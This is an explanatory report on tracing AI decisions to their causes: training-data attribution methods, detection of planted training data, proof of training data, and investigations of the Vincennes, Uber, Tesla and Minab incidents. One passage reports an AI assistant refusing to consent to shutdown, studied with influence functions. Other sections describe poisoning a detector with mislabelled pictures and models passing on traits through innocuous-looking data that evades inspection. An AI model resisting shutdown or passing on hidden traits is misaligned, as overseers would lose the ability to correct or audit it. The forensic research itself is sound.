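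Reading a log can only suggest which message caused a failure. To test this, an investigator can correct the suspected message and let the agents continue from there. If the task then succeeds repeatedly, but usually fails when the original message is left in place, the message affected the outcome. AgenTracer, a newer method, uses such replays to train a language model to find errors. Replaying a task requires the exact versions of all the agents and a copy of whatever they could search or read at the time, which a log of messages alone does not contain.

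### Do explanations help people notice errors?

A faithful explanation is of little use if the operator draws the wrong conclusion from it. Several controlled studies have tested whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes, and the results are often disappointing.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate flat prices in New York with the help of a model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the result. Those who saw a simple formula were better at predicting what the model would do. But when the model made a large error on an unusual flat, people who could see the calculation were worse at correcting it, apparently because the extra information distracted them. The explanation they saw was already simple and accurate, so better attribution methods would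 not have removed the problem.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), by Adebayo and colleagues, found that heatmaps did little to help people judge a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw the classifier's predictions along with heatmaps and had to decide whether it was fit for sale. Some versions had defects, such as training data in which the background gave away the breed. Participants relied mainly on whether the predictions looked right and failed to identify the defective versions from the heatmaps.

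Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A bright patch over the lorry might have the same effect on the drone's operator, by suggesting that the software has good grounds for its label.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced blind agreement when the task was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. Anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by following it to see whether it crosses a wall. An operator can't check a heatmap over a lorry in a similar way, because they don't know what the heatmap of a real tank would look like. An enlarged cut-out of the vehicle would probably help the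 operator more, though it explains nothing about the detector.

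## Experiments on tracing behaviour to training data

If a rerun with a recoloured tarpaulin shows that the green load raised the lorry's score, investigators will want to know which training pictures led the detector to associate green loads with tanks. The answer could help them decide whether to blame the person who collected the pictures, the person who labelled them, or somebody who tampered with them. Several methods score every training picture for its effect on a single output. When researchers check these scores by retraining, some methods are nearly perfect and others are barely better than chance.

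### The retraining test

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced what has become the standard test, the linear datamodeling score. Applied to the lorry, it would work like this:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training pictures, each containing half of them.
2. Train five detectors on each subset, run them on the frame from 06:12, and average their scores for "armoured vehicle".
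3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the pictures in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by actual result, and compute how well the two rankings agree.

With n subsets and no ties, the agreement is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

If a method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and the true order is 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A score of 1 means the predicted order is right, and 0 means it has no correlation with the true order. Researchers compute the score for many test inputs and report the average.

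Random variation between training runs lowers even a good method's score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* measured this on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, where random training caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of data. With R runs per subset, the measured correlation is roughly the true correlation divided by √(1 + 3.43/R), so even a perfect method would score only about 0.77 with five runs. The paper estimates the noise from as few as two runs per subset and corrects for it.

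### Influence functions on large language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Previously, the largest models they had been applied to were vision models with 300 million. Influence functions rely on the curvature of the penalty, and the matrix describing that curvature is enormous for models of this size. The paper used an approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces the matrix with combinations of much smaller ones.

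In one case, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages shared strings of words with the refusal but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The larger model seems to have drawn on a theme rather than wording. But a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in reverse order, which is odd if the model had learned the underlying fact.

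These results are suggestive, but nobody checked them by retraining a 52-billion-parameter model. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions poorly match the results of actual retraining in neural networks, and they tested how well their approximation answers the narrower question that Bae and colleagues had identified. They also searched only a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed other influential passages.

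### TRAK

One can also learn the scores directly from retraining, by training on thousands of random subsets and fitting the contribution of each example to the results. For CIFAR-10, researchers used up to 300,000 trained models. Park and colleagues designed TRAK to get similar accuracy from a handful of models. It has five steps:

1. Treat the network as a linear function of its weights close to their final values. Each picture then becomes a list of slopes, one per weight, that give the effect of a small change in that weight on the output.
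2. Shrink each list from millions of numbers to a few thousand by multiplying it by random numbers. This roughly preserves how similar any two lists are.
3. Apply a formula from 1981 that estimates the leave-one-out effect in logistic regression, a simple statistical model.
4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a different random subset, and combine the results.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set the small ones to zero, since most pictures have hardly any effect on a given output.

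On CIFAR-10, TRAK scored 0.27 using 20 trained models and 20 minutes on one graphics processor. An older form of influence function scored 0.04 and would have taken 20,000 minutes. Fitting attribution scores directly from 5,000 retrained models took 2,500 minutes and scored 0.20, though this method scores higher than TRAK when it has enough models. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, TRAK needed 100 models and about two days to reach 0.19.

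TRAK was a clear advance, but 0.27 is a weak basis for attributing a decision to particular pictures. Allowing for training noise at the ratio given above would raise it only to about 0.35. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), treating the network as linear causes substantial error, but TRAK still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Shrinking the lists too far can destroy even that separation. An investigator could therefore use TRAK to draw up a shortlist of pictures, but shouldn't rely much on their exact order.

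### Going backwards through the training run

Earlier methods predict what a newly trained model would do on average. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead ask how one specific model would have behaved with different training data. They fix the starting weights, the order of the pictures and every other source of chance, so the question has a definite answer. Removing a picture leaves a gap in its batch, and later batches stay the same.

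MAGIC traces a model's output back to its training pictures by saving the model's state during training and then working backwards from the output. At each training step, it calculates how much each picture in the batch changed the weights and how much that change affected the final output.

A model with a single number illustrates the arithmetic. It starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards the example's value. A 4 moves it to 2, and then an 8 moves it to 5. The backward calculation starts with the 8, which moved the model by 3. No later step changed that, so its effect is 3. The 4 moved the model by 2, but the next step halved that, so its effect is 1. Each effect is correct for removing that example alone, since the model would end at 2 without the 8 and at 4 without the 4. Removing both would leave it at 0, a change of 5, but the two effects add up to only 4.

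Ilyas and Engstrom trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and removed a random 1% of the pictures at a time. MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best existing method. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC was less accurate when they removed as much as 20% of the data, for the same reason that the two effects in the example don't add up to 5.

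For each output to be explained, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model. That is slow for a thousand outputs but practical for an inquiry into one lorry, which has only one output to explain. For a radar network that trains in five minutes, MAGIC would take 15 to 25 minutes, compared with thirteen days for leave-one-out retraining.

The main obstacle is that MAGIC works only if training is "smooth", meaning that a small change in the weight given to an example has a steady, predictable effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and adapting them can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method cannot account for the pictures used in those steps. An army would have to ask for smooth, repeatable training before the supplier trains the detector.

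### Successors and an outside check

In *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open AI models, compared several methods of tracing outputs to training data on the same task. The researchers fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on different subsets of that text, and traced 50 outputs back to the training data.

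| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run, step by step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few saved stages of the run, with approximations in between | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed slopes | 0.18 |

Methods that use more of the training run rank higher. The evidence for MAGIC is good because a separate team rebuilt it and got nearly the same score. The methods that need less computation are still useful for very large datasets, since TrackStar's compressed gradients can be stored once and searched for every new question.

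*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, which is meant to reduce the computation MAGIC needs for many outputs. SPELL sends mixtures of outputs backwards through training and then estimates the individual results. For 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, full MAGIC scored 0.91, while SPELL scored 0.45 with a fifth of the backward passes and 0.34 with a tenth. SPELL was more accurate than the other shortcuts but less than half as accurate as full MAGIC.

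Most of the high scores come from small models or from fine-tuning, where researchers train an already trained model a little further. Chen and colleagues' language model had 92 million parameters, and they attributed its outputs only to 2,048 fine-tuning examples. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) attempted the harder case of training from scratch, with language models of up to 1.38 billion parameters. Their method learns small adjustments to a model's internal activity that imitate extra training on a subset of the data. It then calculates a score for each example by assuming that only a few examples matter for any one output. It scored higher than the methods they compared it with and ran over 12 times faster than the strongest of them.

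If the drone's route planner had learned by trial and error, investigators would need another method, because early experience determines what the planner encounters later. *RL-IF* (2026) accounts for this. In tests on two simulated walking robots over two rounds of training, it predicted the effect of removing data substantially better than an older method did.

None of these experiments used an object detector. The drone's detector, with 47 million weights, is much closer in size to the models on which MAGIC succeeded than to a modern language model. But engineers usually start a detector, as Shaya did, from weights that somebody else trained on ordinary photographs. Unless that earlier training run was also recorded, the trace can go back only to the military pictures.

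### Forty frames of the same tank

A method that scores well on random removals may still give a poor answer about related pictures. The forty nearly identical frames of a tank on mud matter together but hardly at all one by one. Removing a random 1% of the data takes out, on average, fewer than one of these frames, so the test hardly ever shows what would happen if all forty were missing, which is what the inquiry needs to know. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, makes the same criticism of methods that add up individual effects.

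*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of data in which the outcome requires at least one of groups 1 and 2, and at least one of groups 3 and 4. A list with one score per group cannot express this rule. For the lorry, groups 1 and 2 could be two videos of tanks on mud, and groups 3 and 4 could be two sets of pictures of green loads.

Gunn proposes an alternative to adding up the effects of individual examples. The developer records extra information during training that a program can later use to predict the result of deleting a chosen set of examples, with an error as small as desired. The resources needed grow with one over the square of the error, so an error of 0.01 means a factor of about 10,000 before other terms. The proof assumes that the model responds stably to changes in its data, an assumption Gunn has checked only on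 a tiny language model.

For now, investigators should use the scores to find training pictures that may have caused the behaviour. If the highest-scoring pictures include many frames from one video, investigators can remove the whole video, retrain the detector several times, and check whether it still marks the lorry.

### Whether the top-ranked examples contain the cause

People readily believe an attribution when the top examples look relevant. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier mistook a sheep for a dog, and the two training pictures scored as most harmful showed a dalmatian and a dog with a sheep. The method also marks the regions within the training pictures that contributed to the error. In a test on CIFAR-10, intervening on those regions reduced the loss on the test picture more than intervening on random ones. The sheep example is the closest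 published parallel to the lorry case. Its explanation is plausible, but the method selects training pictures by comparing gradients, and Park and colleagues found that a closely related measure predicted the results of retraining about as poorly as the older influence functions.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) built a stricter test. They removed every sentence with a certain property from a body of text, such as a grammatical construction or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They then trained one language model from scratch on the full text and another on the reduced text, using up to 5.6 billion tokens. If only the first model learned the property, they knew it came from the removed sentences, and could check whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain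 the property, and the results varied with the property, model size and method.

Sindlinger and colleagues summarise earlier attempts to trace facts to training data, which had poor results. In one, an ordinary keyword search was more reliable than an influence method at finding the sentences that stated a fact. In another, with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting the fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. An investigator who reads the top ten documents may therefore not find the answer in them. The methods may still have been right about influence, since a model might learn a fact from indirect evidence.

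### Finding the words in the training text

Matching text is a simpler way to connect a language model's output to its data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents such a tool, built at the Allen Institute for AI for models whose training text is public and runs to trillions of tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how the tool works. It splits the output into tokens, then uses a sorted index to find the longest run of tokens from the start of each word that also occurs in the training text. It then discards matches that lie inside longer ones. For a short biography of Celine Dion, it matched phrases giving details such as her date of birth and her Eurovision victory.

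Anybody can check a match, unlike an influence score. If the language model at headquarters copied a false sentence about green lorries from an old manual, the tool could find the manual. But a match does not show that the passage caused the output. The same phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it without any one of them. A passage can also influence an output without sharing words with it, as the story about Hal seems to have done.

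*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model that answered moral questions in several languages. Of the matched words, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in its decision, the part that would matter most to an inquiry. Small edits also break exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables in pieces of code. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace then scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing tool at ranking the true source highly.

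The equivalent for pictures is to search the training set for ones that resemble the lorry. Park and colleagues warn that how similar two pictures look does not fully capture the influence of one on the other. A picture of a tank in similar mud might have more influence than a picture of a similar lorry.

### Planted data

An enemy might slip pictures into the training set, such as tanks under blue tarpaulins labelled as lorries, so that the detector later ignores the enemy's tanks. *Poison Forensics* (2022) starts from one confirmed misclassification and works backwards. It groups training examples by their effect on the weights and discards the groups that the misclassification does not depend on, until only suspect examples remain. The method found most of the planted examples in tests on image and malware classifiers. *UTrace* (2024) addresses the same problem for models that several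 organisations train together while keeping their data private, where one of them may be held responsible for an attack.

Other tests plant wrong labels. A mislabelled picture tends to have a large influence on the model's output for that picture, because little else in the data supports the wrong label. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) corrupts 10% of the labels in a set of photographs and uses this influence to look for the errors. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) flips 20% of the labels in several small datasets, then trains the finished model a little further without each example in turn. In one dataset, the effects of leaving out each example separated the flipped labels from the correct ones almost perfectly.

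Random label errors are relatively easy to find because each one is isolated. If an annotator had consistently labelled lorries with long green loads as armoured vehicles, the wrong labels would match one another and none would stand out.

Removing the identified training data and retraining the model is a more convincing test of whether that data caused the behaviour. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on text about hazardous biology and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its answers on the subject. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the penalty on the biology test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. They also describe an experiment in which researchers traced broadly harmful behaviour in a fine-tuned model back to its training data. Filtering out that data reduced the behaviour at least about as much as a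 specialised filter for harmful text did.

These experimenters knew what they were looking for, but investigators examining the lorry would not know at first whether anyone had planted anything. The same association between green loads and tanks could arise innocently if the pictures were all taken in one muddy valley.

### A liking for cats, passed on in numbers

Experiments by Cloud and colleagues in 2025 showed that training data can be harmful without looking harmful. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and answered in the teacher's style ("Purrfect!"), although the training data never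 mentioned cats.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Another team found it in a Google model. Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which takes less computation than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily test this explanation on the models where the effect was most reliable.

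Even if the effect is limited to one kind of fine-tuning, it undermines the common safeguard of inspecting training data. A reviewer who read every line of the numbers would have approved them, and a program searching for the word "cat" would have found nothing. If another model produced a dataset, its clean appearance is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless. Retraining without the numbers would still reveal their effect, because that test does not require anyone to see how the numbers are connected to the behaviour.

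The experiments used language models, so they don't show that a drone's detector could pick up a trait this way. But suppliers increasingly use one model to label or generate data for another. When they do, the provenance record should identify the model that produced each item, including the model's version and instructions, because inspecting the item may not reveal that anything is wrong.

### What the supplier has to keep

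All of these methods require the original training data. The supplier needs to keep an unchanged copy of the exact dataset for each model version and store its hash, because people add pictures, delete duplicates and correct labels after training. MAGIC also requires the starting weights, the random seeds, the order of the batches and either the saved states of the training run or the means to repeat it exactly.

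The record needs to include the annotator and date of each label as well as the labelling instructions. If one person labelled thirty of the forty most influential pictures in one afternoon, the inquiry can question that person and may learn that the instructions never mentioned tarpaulins. A link from a network to its dataset, such as the one Athena AI's developers keep, does not include these details unless someone recorded them.

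Many suppliers release much less. Quirke and colleagues point out that for models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, outsiders have only the final weights. Outsiders can use MAGIC or SOURCE on their own fine-tuning of such a model but not on its original training. Someone with only a finished detector can still train it slightly further with and without a picture, as in the label-flipping test. This measures how sensitive the finished detector is to the picture, which may differ from the picture's effect on the original training.

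### Proving that the weights came from the data

A supplier facing blame for a misidentified lorry has a reason to hand over a cleaner dataset than the one it used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure that can convince a sceptical checker which data produced a set of weights. The paper proposes two checks. In the first, the developer commits in advance to a random seed, which makes it harder to choose a convenient training order afterwards. The second relies on models temporarily fitting recent examples too closely. If a saved stage of the model shows no such effect for pictures it had supposedly just seen, the record is suspect. In experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every known attack on an earlier scheme called proof-of-learning.

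*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training. The checker reruns selected segments, starting each from one set of saved weights and checking whether training on the stated data produces the next set. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole training run, but it can miss falsified segments. If a supplier falsified five segments out of a hundred and the army reran twenty at random, the army would have a 68% chance of rerunning at least one of the falsified segments.

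The first saved stage is a weak point. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a developer who trains on private data and then presents the result as the starting weights. Every later segment would still pass the check. The paper also notes that companies may refuse to reveal their training records for commercial reasons, and that encryption doesn't solve this, because the checker has to decrypt the weights to run the test.

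Proving that a supplier did not use certain data is also harder than proving that it did. *Training Witnesses* (2026) explains that statistical checks can usually establish only that an item was in the training set, and presents a method that can also show that an item was not. Purely cryptographic proofs could do this without requiring trust in the developer, but they require a lot of computation, and some existing versions work only for tiny networks.

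The army may not need anything so elaborate for a detector. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes that the developer combine the hashes of the data, the starting weights and the training settings into one signed hash. Someone with the files can then repeat the entire training and check whether it produces the same weights. This requires controlled rounding and the same type of processor. It would be impractical for a large language model but feasible for a network that trains in minutes or hours. The army could do it when it accepts each new version, while the supplier still has the files and before any question of blame arises.

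## Investigations of real accidents and strikes

Investigators of real incidents rarely get a record as complete as the one for the lorry. They start with whatever data survived, and the organisation that holds it is often the one they may have to blame. Four cases from 1988 to 2026 show how far investigators can trace a decision. They involve a warship's combat system, a self-driving test car, a private car with driver assistance, and a missile strike in a campaign that officers planned with decision-support software.

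### The climb of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force, while the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The ship's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Seven minutes after take-off, they fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

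The Vincennes had Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced combat system. Aegis had no learned component, and its computers stored radar tracks on magnetic tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's formal investigation, could therefore compare the recorded data with what the crew had reported to their captain.

| | Ship's tapes | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude shortly before launch | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
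| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification signal | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100 |

The identification signal comes from a transponder, a device on the aircraft that answers a radio query with a code. Both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The crew associated code 1100 with Iranian F-14s.

The nearby frigate USS Sides had also tracked the aircraft, and its data agreed with the tapes. Fogarty concluded that the airliner had climbed steadily along its assigned route until the missiles hit it, and that Aegis, whose computers had the correct altitude throughout, had worked as designed.

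The false identification probably occurred because the operator's equipment kept accepting transponder replies from Bandar Abbas after the airliner had flown on. He had selected the airliner's symbol on his screen, but this did not move the area from which the equipment accepted replies. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas may have sent the Mode II reply. The investigation could not prove this, but the tapes contained no Mode II reply from the airliner.

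The reported descent is harder to explain. Fogarty's report attributes it mainly to stress and "scenario fulfilment", meaning that once somebody had announced an F-14, crew members unconsciously made later information fit an attack. Later analysts proposed another cause. The system had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for another aircraft, so anyone who asked about the old number would have been given the wrong plane's altitude. Both explanations remain possible because the tapes recorded the altitude for each second, but not which figure a sailor read or what he thought it meant.

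The ship's displays made the mistake easier to make. Altitude appeared as a number on a small readout, and an operator had to compare successive numbers to see whether a plane was climbing. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large displays. The mistake therefore had both human and design causes, although no component had failed.

The Vincennes case shows that an organisation can be open about one link in the chain while withholding another. The Navy held the tapes and investigated itself, but it deserves credit for publishing findings that contradicted its own crew. However, it released only a censored version of the report, and searchers never recovered the airliner's flight recorders, so outsiders had little data of their own. US officials had also said the ship was in international waters. Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior military officer at the time of the shootdown,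 acknowledged only in 1992 that it had been in Iranian waters.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit and killed her at 39 miles an hour. An employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the car.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, obtained the car's logs from Uber and published a timeline in its 2019 report. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was approaching from the left. The car's sensors included radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

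| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Predicted that the object would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Again predicted no movement |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted movement along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switched between no movement and movement along that lane |
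| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted no movement |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted movement along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Placed the object partly in the car's path and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised a collision course and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop and continued to detect her, but whenever its software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The software treated an object classed as "other" with no usable history as stationary. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software reclassified her, it disregarded the earlier positions that showed she was moving. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had made no provision for pedestrians who crossed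 outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. After detecting an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard and the supervisor had a chance to act. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gently. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

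Some arithmetic shows what the delay cost. The software's limit for hard braking was 7 metres per second squared. From 44 miles an hour, or 19.7 metres a second, the stopping distance at that rate is

19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres

Hard braking would have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg if it had begun more than roughly 1.5 seconds before impact, ignoring the moment that brakes need to take hold. Braking immediately with 1.2 seconds left would still have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 miles an hour, but the software waited for one second.

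The investigation could also test how other software would have responded. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a later version of its software, which identified a pedestrian about 88 metres away and would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own emergency braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. These tests support causal claims that the log alone could not support, though both were run by companies with an interest in the result.

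The published timeline doesn't show which features of the lidar data made the system label a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, or which training examples contributed to the error. This gap hardly weakened the findings. Classifiers sometimes switch between labels, and the engineers had decided in ordinary code what the car would do when that happened. The NTSB could criticise those decisions without explaining the classifier's weights.

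A camera inside the car recorded the supervisor looking down repeatedly and looking up only about a second before the impact. Records from the streaming service Hulu showed that her phone was playing a television show. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to the show and was reading work messages on another device. The video showed which way her head was turned but not what she was looking at.

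The excellent record of the crash did not settle how to divide the blame. The NTSB named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and weak state oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

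### The Tesla recording that went missing

George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that required the driver to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

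Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had packed its crash data, including video and messages between its electronic systems, into one file and sent it to Tesla's servers. The car deleted its own copy after the servers confirmed receipt. Uploading the data protects it if the car burns, and deleting the local copy is a sensible way to free memory. But this left Tesla, which would become the defendant, with the only complete copy.

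A Florida police investigator took custody of the car's computers and asked Tesla for help. According to evidence at the trial and reporting by the Washington Post in August 2025, Tesla did not give him the crash file, and a technician at a Tesla service centre told him that the Autopilot computer's data was corrupted. When the victims' side sued, Tesla maintained that it could not find the file.

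The plaintiffs' experts eventually made an exact copy of the data on the Autopilot computer's memory chips. Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the computer's index, and the contents stay in memory until new data overwrites them. In 2024 a hacker known as greentheonly, who specialises in Tesla's software, searched the copy and found the crash data, along with traces of the upload that proved the file had reached Tesla. Tesla then found the file on its servers, more than five years after the crash.

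The recovered data helped the plaintiffs reconstruct the car's approach to the junction. Autopilot had been steering, and the system had detected the parked vehicle and a person near it, but there was no record of an urgent warning to take over. Stored map data marked the area as one where automatic steering should be restricted. Tesla argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. The data supported the claim about the accelerator. The parties disagreed much more about whether Tesla should have let drivers use Autopilot on such roads than about what the car had done.

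In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal and asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, but an appeal could still change the result.

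Tesla's lawyers told the court that the company had been clumsy and had not meant to hide anything. That could be true, since a large company can lose track of one file among millions, but a safe system of custody would work whether or not it was. If the car had sent the police a hash and a receipt when it uploaded the file, the investigator would have known in 2019 which file to demand. Instead, two families needed a lawsuit, paid experts and the luck that the memory had not been erased.

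### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the country's south. The school was close to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Outsiders have reconstructed the last moments of the strike fairly well, but they know the decisions behind it mainly from anonymous officials.

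The strongest public findings come from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, Reuters). It specified the crime as launching indiscriminate attacks that killed civilians or damaged civilian objects (Global Issues, 2026, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

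The mission worked from outside the country. In a speech recorded in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, listed interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite images, videos, photographs, expert information and 75 documents from the Iranian government. These sources also covered Iran's violent suppression of protests, which took up much of the report. Hossain mentioned no American targeting records and said the findings covered only part of the violations.

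Even so, physical evidence can show much about where a missile was going. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that neither an errant missile nor an attack on the neighbouring compound explained the damage. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), from the activist outlet YAC News, quotes the mission's report as finding seven detonation points across the school and the naval base, including direct hits on the centre of the school. It also reports that after the first missile struck the lower floor, a second hit the upper floor, where children had fled.

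An intended point of impact is a set of coordinates, and it does not show whether the people who entered them knew a school was there. President Trump's statement in June that nobody had intentionally attacked a girls' school is therefore compatible with the mission's finding about the building.

The mission also judged that the United States had acted recklessly. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes its finding that American forces directed the strikes at the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and check the building's status worse than negligence. It may be right, but awareness is the hardest part of such a decision to establish from outside. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

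### What officials described, and what they kept

American investigators reached a preliminary conclusion within two weeks. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described the strike as a US "targeting error". The Iranian school had been on an American target list, and officers may have mistaken it for a military site, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

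Futurism, summarising the New York Times, reported that officers at US Central Command had created the strike's coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Bloomberg, citing people involved in the Pentagon's review, reported that the site had an outdated label, the Maven Smart System recommended it as a target, and people then approved the strike.

Palantir's Maven software brings many kinds of military data together on one screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the example of computer-vision models that find and label possible targets in live drone or satellite video, and notes that people can check the labels. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) calls Maven a data-fusion and decision-support program. None of these accounts describes it as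 an autonomous weapon.

The US government apparently had correct information about the site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the systems holding the information did not communicate with one another. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images also showed new walls and a separate entrance. But a reviewer with outdated information who did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the label.

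Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. They could be right even if Maven recommended the school, because the building would probably not have been on the list with a correct label, and planners using the outdated label without Maven might have made the same mistake. The label is therefore a better-supported cause than Maven. However, Semafor also reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. If the faster pace removed a check at which someone would have compared the images, the software contributed to the deaths without making an error.

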